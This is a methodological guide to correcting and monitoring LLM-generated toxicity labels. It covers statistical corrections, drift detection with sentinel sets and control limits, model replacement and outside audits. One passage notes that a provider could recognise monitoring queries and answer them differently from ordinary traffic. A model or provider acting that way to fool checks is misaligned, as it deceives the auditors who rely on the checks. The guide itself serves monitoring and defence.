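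Of 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for labelling errors. They recommend a simple test for differential errors, using texts that have both human and automatic labels. The researcher fits one model that predicts the automatic label from the human label alone, and a second that adds the study's other variables. If the second model fits significantly better, the errors are differential. The test can miss differential errors when the sample is small, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the errors are not differential.

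Their own correction, maximum likelihood adjustment, estimates two models together. One describes the relationship under study, and the other how the automatic label depends on the true label and the other variables. Where a text has no human label, the method considers both possible labels and weights each by its probability. The researchers simulated four situations, with automatic classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate. In one, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Of the correction methods they compared, only theirs approached the right answer in all four. However, it relies on a correct model of the errors, and can fail if that model leaves out which group a text mentions when the labeller over-flags texts that mention that group.

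### Measuring the error with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require a model of the errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the automatic labels and subtract their average error, which they measure on a random sample with human labels:

estimate = average LLM label on N texts − average of (LLM label − human label) on n texts

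For example, an LLM might label 20,000 comments that mention the group, while both the LLM and people label a random sample of 1,000 similar comments. A typical sample contains 100 toxic comments, of which the LLM flags 80, and 900 harmless ones, of which it flags 108. The LLM therefore flags 188 comments instead of 100, an excess of 8.8 percentage points. Subtracting this excess from the 18.8% it flags among the 20,000 gives a corrected estimate that 10% are toxic.

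The standard error of the estimate is √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the LLM labels ÷ N). With many unlabelled texts, the second term is small, so the standard error depends mainly on how much the errors vary. With human labels alone, the standard error is √(variance of the human labels ÷ n). The LLM labels therefore reduce the standard error only if the errors vary less than the human labels do.

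In the example, the LLM labels don't help for the over-flagged group. The error is +1 for 10.8% of comments, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.120, compared with only 0.09 for the human labels. Adding 20,000 LLM labels therefore widens the margin of error from 1.9 points to 2.2. For comments that don't mention the group, the errors have a variance of 0.038, and the same number of LLM labels narrows the margin from 1.9 points to 1.3. The method removes the bias in both cases, but it saves human labour only where the LLM labels are fairly accurate to begin with.

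A later version, PPI++, gives the LLM labels a weight that depends on how useful they are. In this example, the best weight for the over-flagged group is about 0.4, and the margin falls to 1.6 points. If the LLM's labels were worthless, the weight would be close to zero and the result would be close to the one from human labels alone.

### Design-based supervised learning, step by step

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions. It replaces each label with a number that is correct on average:

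1. The researcher draws a random sample for human labelling and records each text's probability of selection, π.
2. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict the human label, using the LLM's label and other information such as the group mentioned. The researcher divides the data into several parts and makes predictions for each part with a model trained on the others, so that no text influences its own prediction.
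3. Each text without a human label gets the model's prediction, g. Each text with a human label Y gets g + (Y − g)/π.
4. The researcher runs the regression on these numbers, known as pseudo-outcomes, instead of the LLM's labels.

Suppose people label 1,000 of 20,000 comments that mention the group, so π is 0.05. About 42.6% of the flagged comments are actually toxic, so the model predicts 0.426 for each flagged comment, and those that nobody has checked keep that value. A flagged comment that people have checked and found toxic gets 0.426 + 0.574/0.05 = 11.9, and one they have found harmless gets 0.426 − 0.426/0.05 = −8.1. These values make no sense as labels for individual comments, and a moderation team couldn't use them. They work in a regression because each checked comment stands in for 20, and the large positive and negative values balance out.

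A poor prediction model makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided every text had a known chance of selection greater than zero. Checking only flagged comments, or only the texts for which the LLM's reported confidence is lowest, violates this condition. The method also requires the whole collection at the outset, so a sample from last year's posts can't correct this year's labels.

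Basic prediction-powered inference has similar requirements. The human-labelled and unlabelled texts must come from the same population, and the labeller must not depend on the human labels used for the correction. A team that rewrites its prompt after looking at those labels should therefore draw a new sample.

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets, including one of 500 texts labelled for toxicity. The LLM, Flan-UL2, agreed with the toxicity labels only 56.6% of the time, and its raw labels gave an estimate wrong by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer 94.8% of the time. But the LLM was so inaccurate that adding its labels to the 100 human labels only reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.9. On misinformation, where the LLM was 77.6% accurate, its labels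 reduced the typical error from 5.0 points to 4.3.

Software exists for both methods. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, the Python package ppi_py corrects errors in the outcome of a regression, while the R package dsl also handles errors in the explanatory variables. A study of what makes comments toxic could use either, but a study of whether toxicity drives users away needs dsl, because toxicity is then an explanatory variable. Another R package, postpi, implements an older method. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that this method gives valid results only under very strong assumptions, while prediction-powered inference kept false findings at the intended rate.

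### Sampling a small group

If 5,000 of 100,000 comments mention the group, a simple random sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 of them. The researcher can instead draw 500 from the 5,000 (π = 0.1) and 500 from the other 95,000 (π ≈ 0.0053). Both correction methods can account for the unequal sampling probabilities. The table gives approximate margins of error for the gap between the two sets, using the error rates from the worked example.

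| Comments that people label | Human labels alone | Human labels plus corrected LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| **50 about the group, 950 others** | ±8.5 points | ±7.2 points |
| **500 about the group, 500 others** | ±3.7 points | ±2.8 points |

Choosing the sample well reduces the margin much more than adding 100,000 LLM labels does. Because the LLM is less reliable on comments about the group, a split of about 580 to 420 would be slightly better still.

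With small samples, the confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In simulated audits by Yue and Vance, uniform samples often left out the few comments that most affected an estimate. In the worst cases, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value only 55% of the time, and those from design-based supervised learning did so 79% of the time. A small demographic group could cause the same problem. Their own method, Threadsafe, chooses more of the comments that strongly affect the estimate and are hard to predict, and records each comment's probability of being chosen. Its intervals were reliable with 250 or more human labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were three quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning. The audits covered conversation patterns such as the rise of toxicity in long threads, so the gain could differ for demographic comparisons.

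More elaborate sampling doesn't always help. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a method that collects more human labels from the demographic groups whose labels differ most from the LLM's. In three datasets, none of 21 tests found a significant difference in the LLM's error rate between groups of annotators, which left little to gain from sampling some groups more than others. Storing the LLM's probabilities for each label is a cheaper improvement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using these probabilities instead of the final labels can make a corrected regression more precise.

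### When the human labels are biased too

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, the correction will reproduce their mistake, and the confidence interval will make the result look trustworthy. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured how much errors in human labels distort the results, using about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages that crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks. They estimated how much less likely logged-in users were to make such attacks, and treated labels from a separate panel of crowdworkers as the truth.

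By this standard, the correct regression coefficient was −1.42. The estimate from an automatic classifier's labels was off by 0.39. The researchers then applied design-based supervised learning, with two crowdworkers labelling a random 10% of the comments. The estimate was still off by 0.33, and none of the 95% confidence intervals from 200 repetitions contained the correct value. Taking a majority label didn't help much, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult comments.

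In their solution, an expert or a review panel settles the label for some of the texts that ordinary annotators have labelled. The method uses these final labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier. This removed nearly all the bias. The typical error was 0.083, compared with 0.098 when the researchers used only the final labels.

In these tests, having people label 10% to 20% of the texts and review 10% to 25% of those worked well. For a collection of millions of texts, the number of labels matters more than the share of texts labeled. Reviewers should concentrate on disagreements but also check some texts on which the annotators agree, since two people who misread a dialect may agree on the wrong label. Any bias in the reviewers' decisions carries over into the corrected results.

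### How often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 LLMs and several prompts for each task. The tasks included labelling hate speech, political ideology and misinformation. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another. They compared each conclusion with the one drawn from the human labels for the same texts.

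The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. This error rate is an average of two rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%. Even when the labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

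Accurate labels gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among human annotators didn't predict a lower risk. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, so a researcher who wanted one could nearly always get it. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, or report the results from every combination they tried.

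The 31% figure does not measure the share of published findings that are wrong. The test counts a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence is nearly the same, and errors were most common close to the 0.05 threshold. Just over half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword, a comparison few researchers would have planned. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so toxicity labels for contested remarks about a group could be less reliable than the labels in this test.

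Corrections reduced false findings but also missed more real differences. Replacing some LLM labels with human ones, without further correction, left the rate of false findings at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced it substantially. Confidence-driven inference, which has people label the texts that the LLM probably got wrong and adjusts for that selection, brought it down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture of labels did. Much of this loss occurs because a small human sample can't reliably detect a small difference. The uncorrected analysis detects more real differences partly because so many of its results are statistically significant, whether or not the differences are real.

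Human labels alone did better on average than any of these combinations. With 100 human labels, false findings fell to around 10%, and with 1,000 the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%. This seems to conflict with the results of Egami and colleagues, whose method was usually at least as precise as human labels alone. Dataset size may explain part of the difference. The datasets Baumann and colleagues tested had at most 10,000 texts, and the human sample could be as much as 70% of a dataset. When the sample is that large, the LLM labels add few texts.

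### When to use human labels alone

TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to start with human labels and use automatic ones only if the answer is still too uncertain. If the human-labeled comments were sampled at random, their labels can be reused for the correction. Human labels alone may be enough to detect a large difference. If 15% of comments about one group and 10% of comments about another are toxic, about 680 human labels per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

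LLM labels become more valuable as the difference between groups gets smaller. Detecting a difference between 12% and 10% takes about 3,800 human labels per group. With the error rates from the worked example and a very large collection of texts, using corrected LLM labels would reduce this to about 2,100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the labels cost and whether the team can do the sampling and statistics correctly.

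Human labels alone are also the better choice when the collection is small, when the LLM performs badly on the group being studied, or when a false finding, such as that one community is unusually hostile, would do serious harm. A pilot sample of a few hundred texts from each group can show roughly how much the LLM would add. If the LLM's errors vary nearly as much as the human labels do, the money for running and correcting it would be better spent on more annotators.

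## Monitoring a pipeline after launch

Validation results, and the error rates that researchers use to correct a percentage, describe the pipeline as it was when the team tested it. Afterwards, the provider may update the model, the team may edit the prompt, and people may start writing differently. Any of these can cause drift, a change over time in the pipeline's labels or error rates. Drift can affect comments about one group but not most others, so it may not show up in overall accuracy.

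### How Perspective API's scores changed

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without letting users stay on an older version. It announced some updates in an online group but, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, said it couldn't announce all of them there. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old texts. The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 passages of web text that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic writing. Its creators had scored the opening of each passage, the prompt, before September 2020.

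When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although their counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and that for a phrase naming an Indian man's mother fell from 0.84 to 0.01. Prompts containing "black" or "white" were also often no longer labeled toxic. The retraining probably removed some over-flagging, but it also made old and new scores impossible to compare. A researcher who combined them could have wrongly concluded that writing about India had become less toxic, when only the tool had changed.

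Comparisons between toxicity scores produced at different times were common. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, scored each model's output when the model joined and kept the result. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM's launch. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. For one method of making models less toxic, published months earlier, a measure of worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text.

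After Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with it. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it won't directly help users move to another tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, but the archive can't score new text.

### When the model changes

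When a team uses an LLM through a provider, the name it calls the model by may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has an alias ending in "latest". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

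Dated version names should prevent this, but users have to trust the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check. Before an LLM produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some endpoints report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and asked for one token back. They compared the average log probabilities from each set of 24 requests with those from the next 24.

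The researchers found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None involved the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. GPT-4o appeared to change once on Microsoft's Azure service in the second half of 2025, but a dated version on OpenAI's own service did not, so the host can matter as much as the model's name. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company hosting such a model can still alter the software, compress the model or add instructions. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

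The method can't identify the cause of a change or show whether the change would alter any toxicity label. The researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, so they may have missed smaller ones.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents. A measure of the evaluator's influence on the agents averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced model update. That is possible, but a fault elsewhere, such as software that stopped reading the answers correctly, could also produce exactly zero every time. A team can't tell these explanations apart without a record of the raw answers.

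Some labels also change when nothing has been updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2023 study in which repeating a question to the same version of a model changed the answer 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% of the time for GPT-4. A team has to know this background rate before it can recognise drift.

### When the prompt or policy changes

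A team's own edits can change labels more than a provider's update does. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as the model or the wording of the prompt could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared two GPT-5 prompts for detecting adult content, one meant to minimise false positives and the other to balance errors. The balanced prompt caught about 24 percentage points more of the prohibited content, but its false positive rate was 17 points higher.

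A new policy also changes which labels are correct. Before changing the model, Pinterest has its experts relabel an existing reference set under the new policy, then compares the old and new labels to measure how much the policy has changed. The team then tests the revised prompt against the new labels.

For example, a platform might decide to permit reclaimed slurs, leading annotators to change 30 of 500 reference labels from toxic to harmless. If the revised prompt stops flagging those 30 texts and 25 others that are still labeled toxic, the 25 are new errors. A team that looked only at the total number of flags would see it fall by 55 and might attribute the whole drop to the policy change.

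### When the incoming text changes

Even an unchanged model and prompt can become less accurate as language changes. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. Some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on those from 2022.

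A change in the mix of posts probably explains most of this fall, rather than a growing failure to recognise hate. One model labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about half to about 30%. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the error rates stay the same. The published figures imply that GPT-4o detected about 80% of hateful posts in both years. Its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%, but the 2017 figures seem to come from only about 120 posts, so the rise could be due to chance. A monitoring team should therefore track the two error rates separately instead of relying on F1.

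A second experiment tested new words more directly, using 341 pairs of sentences in which a recent word or phrase replaced an older one of similar meaning. GPT-4o gave the two sentences different labels in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Some of these changes might have happened with any rewording. Scores on established hate speech benchmarks didn't predict which models would do well in either experiment, so a good score is weak evidence that a model will handle new slang well.

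News events can also raise error rates, even when they bring no new vocabulary. After an attack on a mosque, for example, many more comments about Muslims may quote abuse to condemn it. A labeller that often mislabels such counter-speech as toxic will then have a higher false positive rate for comments about Muslims.

### Pinning and logging versions

A team should request a dated model version where the provider offers one. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has more control, because it can keep the same file indefinitely. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for LLM annotation in software engineering research, notes that outputs still vary somewhat when the file is fixed, for example because of random choices during text generation.

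For every label, the log should contain:

- the model version, the host and the date and time of the request
- the full prompt, including any examples, and the version of the policy
- the settings for generating text
- the raw answer, the label the software extracted from it and any score and threshold
- the text's identifier, the groups it mentions and any later human decision

The date on which a model answered matters even when its version is pinned. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats it as part of the measurement, along with the model version and request settings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* warns that researchers may be unable to recover an old model or its output later, which is a reason to keep the raw answers.

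### Pinterest's two checks

Pinterest has published an unusually detailed account of its monitoring. To measure how often users saw prohibited content, it used to have three people judge each item, but an LLM now does most of this work. Tian and colleagues describe two regular checks. The first uses the same model and prompt to rescore a fixed version of the expert-labelled set. Because the items and settings stay the same, a clear change in the results points to a fault or update in the system. The second measures performance on the newest items in the set, which can reveal that the system is failing to keep up with new content.

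At Pinterest, people also check a random subsample of each day's items, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company breaks down its results by country, the age of the content and the part of the app where people saw it. A team concerned about demographic bias would need a further breakdown by the groups that texts mention or hint at.

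For a toxicity pipeline, the fixed set is a sentinel set, a collection of texts with reference labels that the team rescores at intervals. Comparing it with fresh random samples helps to identify the cause of drift:

| Sentinel set | Fresh samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Changed** | Changed | The model, prompt or software changed |
| **Unchanged** | Changed | The incoming text or the human annotators' standards changed |
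| **Changed** | Unchanged | The change affects texts that are now rare, or the fresh sample is too small to show it |
| **Unchanged** | Unchanged | Any drift is too small to detect |

The team can check whether annotators' standards have changed by mixing some texts that people labelled months ago into each new batch. If annotators now call more of those texts toxic, a rise in missed abuse may be due to their stricter standards rather than a change in the model.

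### Fresh samples and control limits

The team should draw fresh samples at random from all the comments about a group, flagged or not, and have people label them without seeing the LLM's answers. The measured error rate will vary from week to week by chance. A control limit marks how far it can move before the team investigates. A common choice is three standard errors from the baseline, known as a three-sigma limit:

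limit = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a pipeline flagged 4% of harmless mentions of a group at launch. With 500 harmless mentions in each new sample, the standard error is 0.88 percentage points and the upper limit is about 6.6%. The table shows the limit for other sample sizes and the chance that one sample will exceed that limit after a real increase.

| Harmless mentions in the sample | Upper limit | Chance of detecting a rise to 6% | Chance of detecting a rise to 8% |
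|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 9.9% | 8% | 28% |
| **500** | 6.6% | 25% | 86% |
| **2,000** | 5.3% | 90% | nearly 100% |

A weekly sample of 500 texts will usually be enough to detect a doubling of the false positive rate at once, but a rise to 6% could take a month or more to detect. Pooling four weekly samples gives 2,000 texts, which would probably be enough to detect the smaller rise. A team can use the weekly samples to check for sudden changes and the pooled samples to check for gradual ones.

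These limits treat the 4% baseline as exact. If the baseline was estimated from only 500 texts, the upper limit should be about 7.7% to allow for that added uncertainty. It is therefore worth labelling more texts before launch than in any later week.

Missed abuse is again harder to measure. With a baseline miss rate of 20% and 100 toxic comments about the group in the sample, the upper limit is 32%. Finding 100 toxic comments in a random sample might require labelling 1,000 comments or more. Most teams will have to measure misses monthly or quarterly in fresh samples and rely on the sentinel set in between.

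### Rescoring a sentinel set

A sentinel set can detect smaller changes because the texts stay the same. Suppose it contains 500 harmless mentions of a group, of which the pipeline flagged 20 at launch. When the team rescores the set, 14 texts have turned toxic and 2 have turned back to harmless:

| | Flagged now | Not flagged now |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged at launch** | 18 | 2 |
| **Not flagged at launch** | 14 | 466 |

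The false positive rate has risen from 4% to 6.4%. In a fresh sample, 6.4% would be within the three-sigma limit of 6.6%, which allows for the chance that a different 500 texts are harder to label. The sentinel set uses the same texts each time, so harder texts can't explain the rise. With so few changes, the team should use the exact version of McNemar's test. If each of the 16 changed labels were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would be 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) ÷ 2¹⁶, or about 0.004. That is good reason to investigate the rise, even though the new rate is below the control limit for a fresh sample.

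The test assumes that the team chose the texts without looking at how the pipeline labelled them. If the team kept only harmless texts that the pipeline had labelled correctly, any later change would be from harmless to toxic, and ordinary randomness would look like drift. Scoring the set several times before launch shows how many labels change by chance.

Each result should be compared with the launch baseline as well as the previous week's result. If the pipeline labeled one more harmless text as toxic each week than the week before, no weekly comparison would raise an alarm, but the false positive rate would climb from 4% to 14.4% within a year.

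The team also has to send the sentinel texts the same way each time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that scores jumped from one day to the next for every chatbot tested, probably because the items were in a different order. A pipeline that labels comments in batches should keep the sentinel texts in the same batches and the same order.

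A team should next check whether the drift differs across groups. If the rate for comments about Muslims rose from 4% to 6.4% and the rate for comments about Christians rose just as much, the drift may not be specific to comments about Muslims. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, faced a similar problem with an LLM that searched the web to check whether citations were real. Partway through the study, its searches became less reliable and it began to reject genuine works. Naboulsi tested whether this was a differential error, one that affected some experimental conditions more than others.

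### Refusals, unreadable answers and appeals

A sentinel set and fresh samples can miss texts that never receive a usable label. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends monitoring refusals as well as thresholds and sensitivity to each category of abuse. A team should count refusals separately for each group, since uneven refusal rates skew the data.

Changes in the format of a model's answers can also raise the miss rate. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models on programming tasks and found that some added explanations or wrapped their answers in extra data. A toxicity pipeline's parser might treat such answers as harmless by default. If a model missed 20% of toxic texts and 5% of its correct flags then became unreadable, the miss rate would rise to 24% without any change in the model's judgement. Unreadable answers should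 therefore have their own category in the log.

The share of appeals about a group's posts that reviewers uphold is an easily obtained warning sign of over-flagging. It is more useful than the number of appeals, which also rises when a platform removes more posts. Still, many people never appeal, and those who do may not be typical. Appeals also don't cover abuse that the pipeline missed. User reports cover some of it, but at Pinterest the measured share of prohibited content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. A sudden change in the upheld share or in confirmed reports is a reason to draw an extra random sample, but neither figure is an estimate of the error rate.

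### Alarm rules

Testing eight groups every week at the 5% level gives 8 × 52 × 0.05, or about 21 false alarms a year. Staff may well ignore a real alarm after investigating that many false ones. Three-sigma limits would give about one false alarm a year. For the sentinel set, a threshold of 0.01 would give at most about four, which is tolerable because the first response is to run the set again.

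The team should decide on triggers and responses before launch. One possible set is:

| Signal | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| **Log probabilities** | A shift far outside the endpoint's usual variation | Rescore the sentinel set that day |
| **Sentinel set** | A p-value below 0.01 for any group | Rescore it again, and if the change persists, return to the previous version or have people check that group's flags |
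| **Fresh sample** | An error rate outside the three-sigma limits | Have other annotators recheck the errors, then look for new words and topics |
| **Refusals and unreadable answers** | Twice the usual rate for a group, with at least 20 cases | Send the texts to people and check the parser |
| **Appeals** | A clear rise in the share upheld for a group | Label an extra random sample of that group's flagged posts |

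Chauvin and colleagues calculated that checking log probabilities every hour would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, which connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. Teams that can't get log probabilities can rescore a small part of the sentinel set every day and the whole set every week.

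An apparent surge in abuse should also trigger a check of the labeller. Suppose 2% of comments about a group are toxic and the pipeline catches 80% of the toxic ones. If its false positive rate rises from 4% to 6.4%, the share of comments it flags rises from 5.5% to 7.9%. A dashboard would show a 43% increase in abuse even though the comments hadn't changed.

Pinterest is suspicious of sudden increases for this reason. When an alert fires, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the ones that most affect the result to experts. If the labeller caused the increase, they measure its error rates again and correct the figures for the affected days. Pinterest doesn't use these labels to remove posts. A platform that does would also need to review the posts it removed since the last good check and restore any it flagged wrongly. At 10,000 harmless mentions a week, a rise of 2.4 percentage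 points in the rate of wrong flags means 240 more of them each week until the problem is fixed.

### Sentinel sets that leak or age

A sentinel set becomes misleading if its texts or labels have influenced the pipeline. This can happen when the team publishes the texts, when a provider trains on its customers' data, or when someone copies a few sentinel texts into the prompt as examples. Less obviously, it also happens when engineers try dozens of prompts on the set and keep the one with the best score. That score will be partly luck, so the prompt's error rate will probably be higher on new text.

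Pinterest uses its expert-labelled set both to improve prompts and to monitor them. Comparing new results on this set with the same pipeline's earlier ones can still reveal a sudden change, but the measured error rates may be too low because the prompts were refined on the same texts. It is safer to divide the labelled texts into one part for writing prompts, another for weekly monitoring and a small reserve that the team scores only a few times a year. If the error rate is much lower on the weekly set than on the reserve or the fresh samples, the weekly texts have probably influenced the prompts.

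Sentinel texts should also look like ordinary traffic. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could in principle recognise monitoring requests and keep its answers to them the same while changing its other answers. They think the risk to the provider's reputation makes this unlikely, and mixing sentinel texts with normal comments makes it harder.

A more common problem is that the test set goes out of date. A set from 2024 contains none of the slurs that first appeared in 2026, and some of its labels may no longer match how a community uses a word. The pipeline can perform perfectly on this set and still miss much of the current abuse. A team can add recent texts every few months, especially those that the pipeline got wrong in fresh samples or that look unlike anything already in the set. Errors make up a larger share of these additions than of normal traffic, so error rates on the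 updated set are not estimates of error rates on the platform.

Pinterest numbers each version of its set and never changes a version afterwards. When a team introduces a new version, it should score the old and new sets on the same day with the same pipeline. If the false positive rate is 4% on the old set and 7% on the new one, the difference comes from the texts, and 7% becomes the baseline. If the team scored only the new set, it could conclude that the model had got worse when the texts were just harder.

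### Replacing a model

A team will eventually switch models, because the provider retires the pinned version or a better model appears. Switching can change the labels more than months of drift. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, scores from four model settings moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 over 25 days, but differed from other models' scores by 0.67 to 0.88 on the same day. On Pinterest's adult content set, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 13.5 percentage points more prohibited content than GPT-4.1, but its false positive rate was nearly 28 points higher. A newer or larger model may therefore improve one error rate and make the other much worse.

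The safest way to switch is to run both models for a while:

1. **Set the conditions.** Before seeing any results, the team decides how much worse the new model may be for any group, for example no more than 1 percentage point on false positives and 3 points on misses.
2. **Adapt the prompt.** The old prompt may not suit the new model. The team revises it and chooses any threshold on texts reserved for this purpose.
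3. **Score the sentinel set and matched pairs.** A model that fails clearly for one group goes no further.
4. **Run both models on live text.** For several weeks, both label every comment, but only the old model's labels take effect.
5. **Have people label the disagreements.** They do this for each group without knowing which model flagged the text.
6. **Switch and watch closely.** The team keeps the old model available for as long as it can, and sets new baselines and control limits.

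Labelling only the disagreements saves a great deal of work in the fifth step. Suppose 5,000 comments mention a group during the trial, and the models disagree on 300 of them:

| | People judge it harmless | People judge it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the new model flags it (180)** | 130 | 50 |
| **Only the old model flags it (120)** | 40 | 80 |

The new model makes 90 more wrong flags than the old one and misses 30 more toxic comments. The other 4,700 comments can't affect these differences, because both models gave them the same label. If about 4,500 of the comments are harmless and 500 are toxic, the new model's false positive rate is 2 percentage points higher and its miss rate is 6 percentage points higher. It fails both conditions, although it flagged only 60 more comments in total. The team would still need a random sample to learn the actual error rates, since both models may make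 many of the same mistakes.

Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough to approve a model, because a small test may miss a serious problem. The confidence interval should exclude any worsening beyond the agreed limit. In the sentinel example, where 14 labels changed to toxic and 2 changed to non-toxic, the rise of 2.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 4.0 points. A team with a limit of 1 point can't approve that change, and neither can a team with a limit of 3 points, because the true rise might be 4.

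For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference that Baumann and colleagues tested, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed the difference. Changing models halfway through a study could have a similar effect, particularly if most texts about one group come from the later period. The cleanest solution is to relabel the whole collection with the new model. If that costs too much, the researcher can have both models and human annotators label a random sample from each period, then correct each period's results using the error rates of the model that labeled it.

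Teams that still use Perspective API have until the end of December 2026 to collect its scores for comparison with a replacement. They can score a sample of their own texts for each group, record the date and threshold with every score, and have people label the same texts. After the service closes, they can test any replacement against those labels.

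## Outside audits, legal duties and appeals

A team that monitors its own pipeline chooses the test texts and reference labels and decides which results to publish. Researchers, regulators and users whose posts were removed can check that work only if they have some access to the pipeline.

Published research offers limited evidence about bias in automated hate speech detection. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies on the subject from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. The figure covers only reporting, so some of the 20 may have tested too few texts to find a gap between groups.

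### What an auditor needs

The 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services relied only on queries. It took more than a year, and providers can charge for every query, as David Hartmann explains in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025).

An auditor who can query a moderation service can measure its error rates on texts that already have reference labels, run matched pairs, and repeat both later to detect a change. But the service is only one part of a platform's pipeline, and queries don't show which threshold the platform uses, what its reviewers overrule or which posts it finally removes. Hartmann says that until recently it was nearly impossible to assess what Facebook, Instagram or TikTok took down.

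| What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries only** | Error rates on the auditor's own texts, and the effect of changing the group named | Errors on real posts after thresholds and human review |
| **The prompt, threshold and version log as well** | Whether a particular rule, cut-off or update produces a gap | How many real posts the gap affects |
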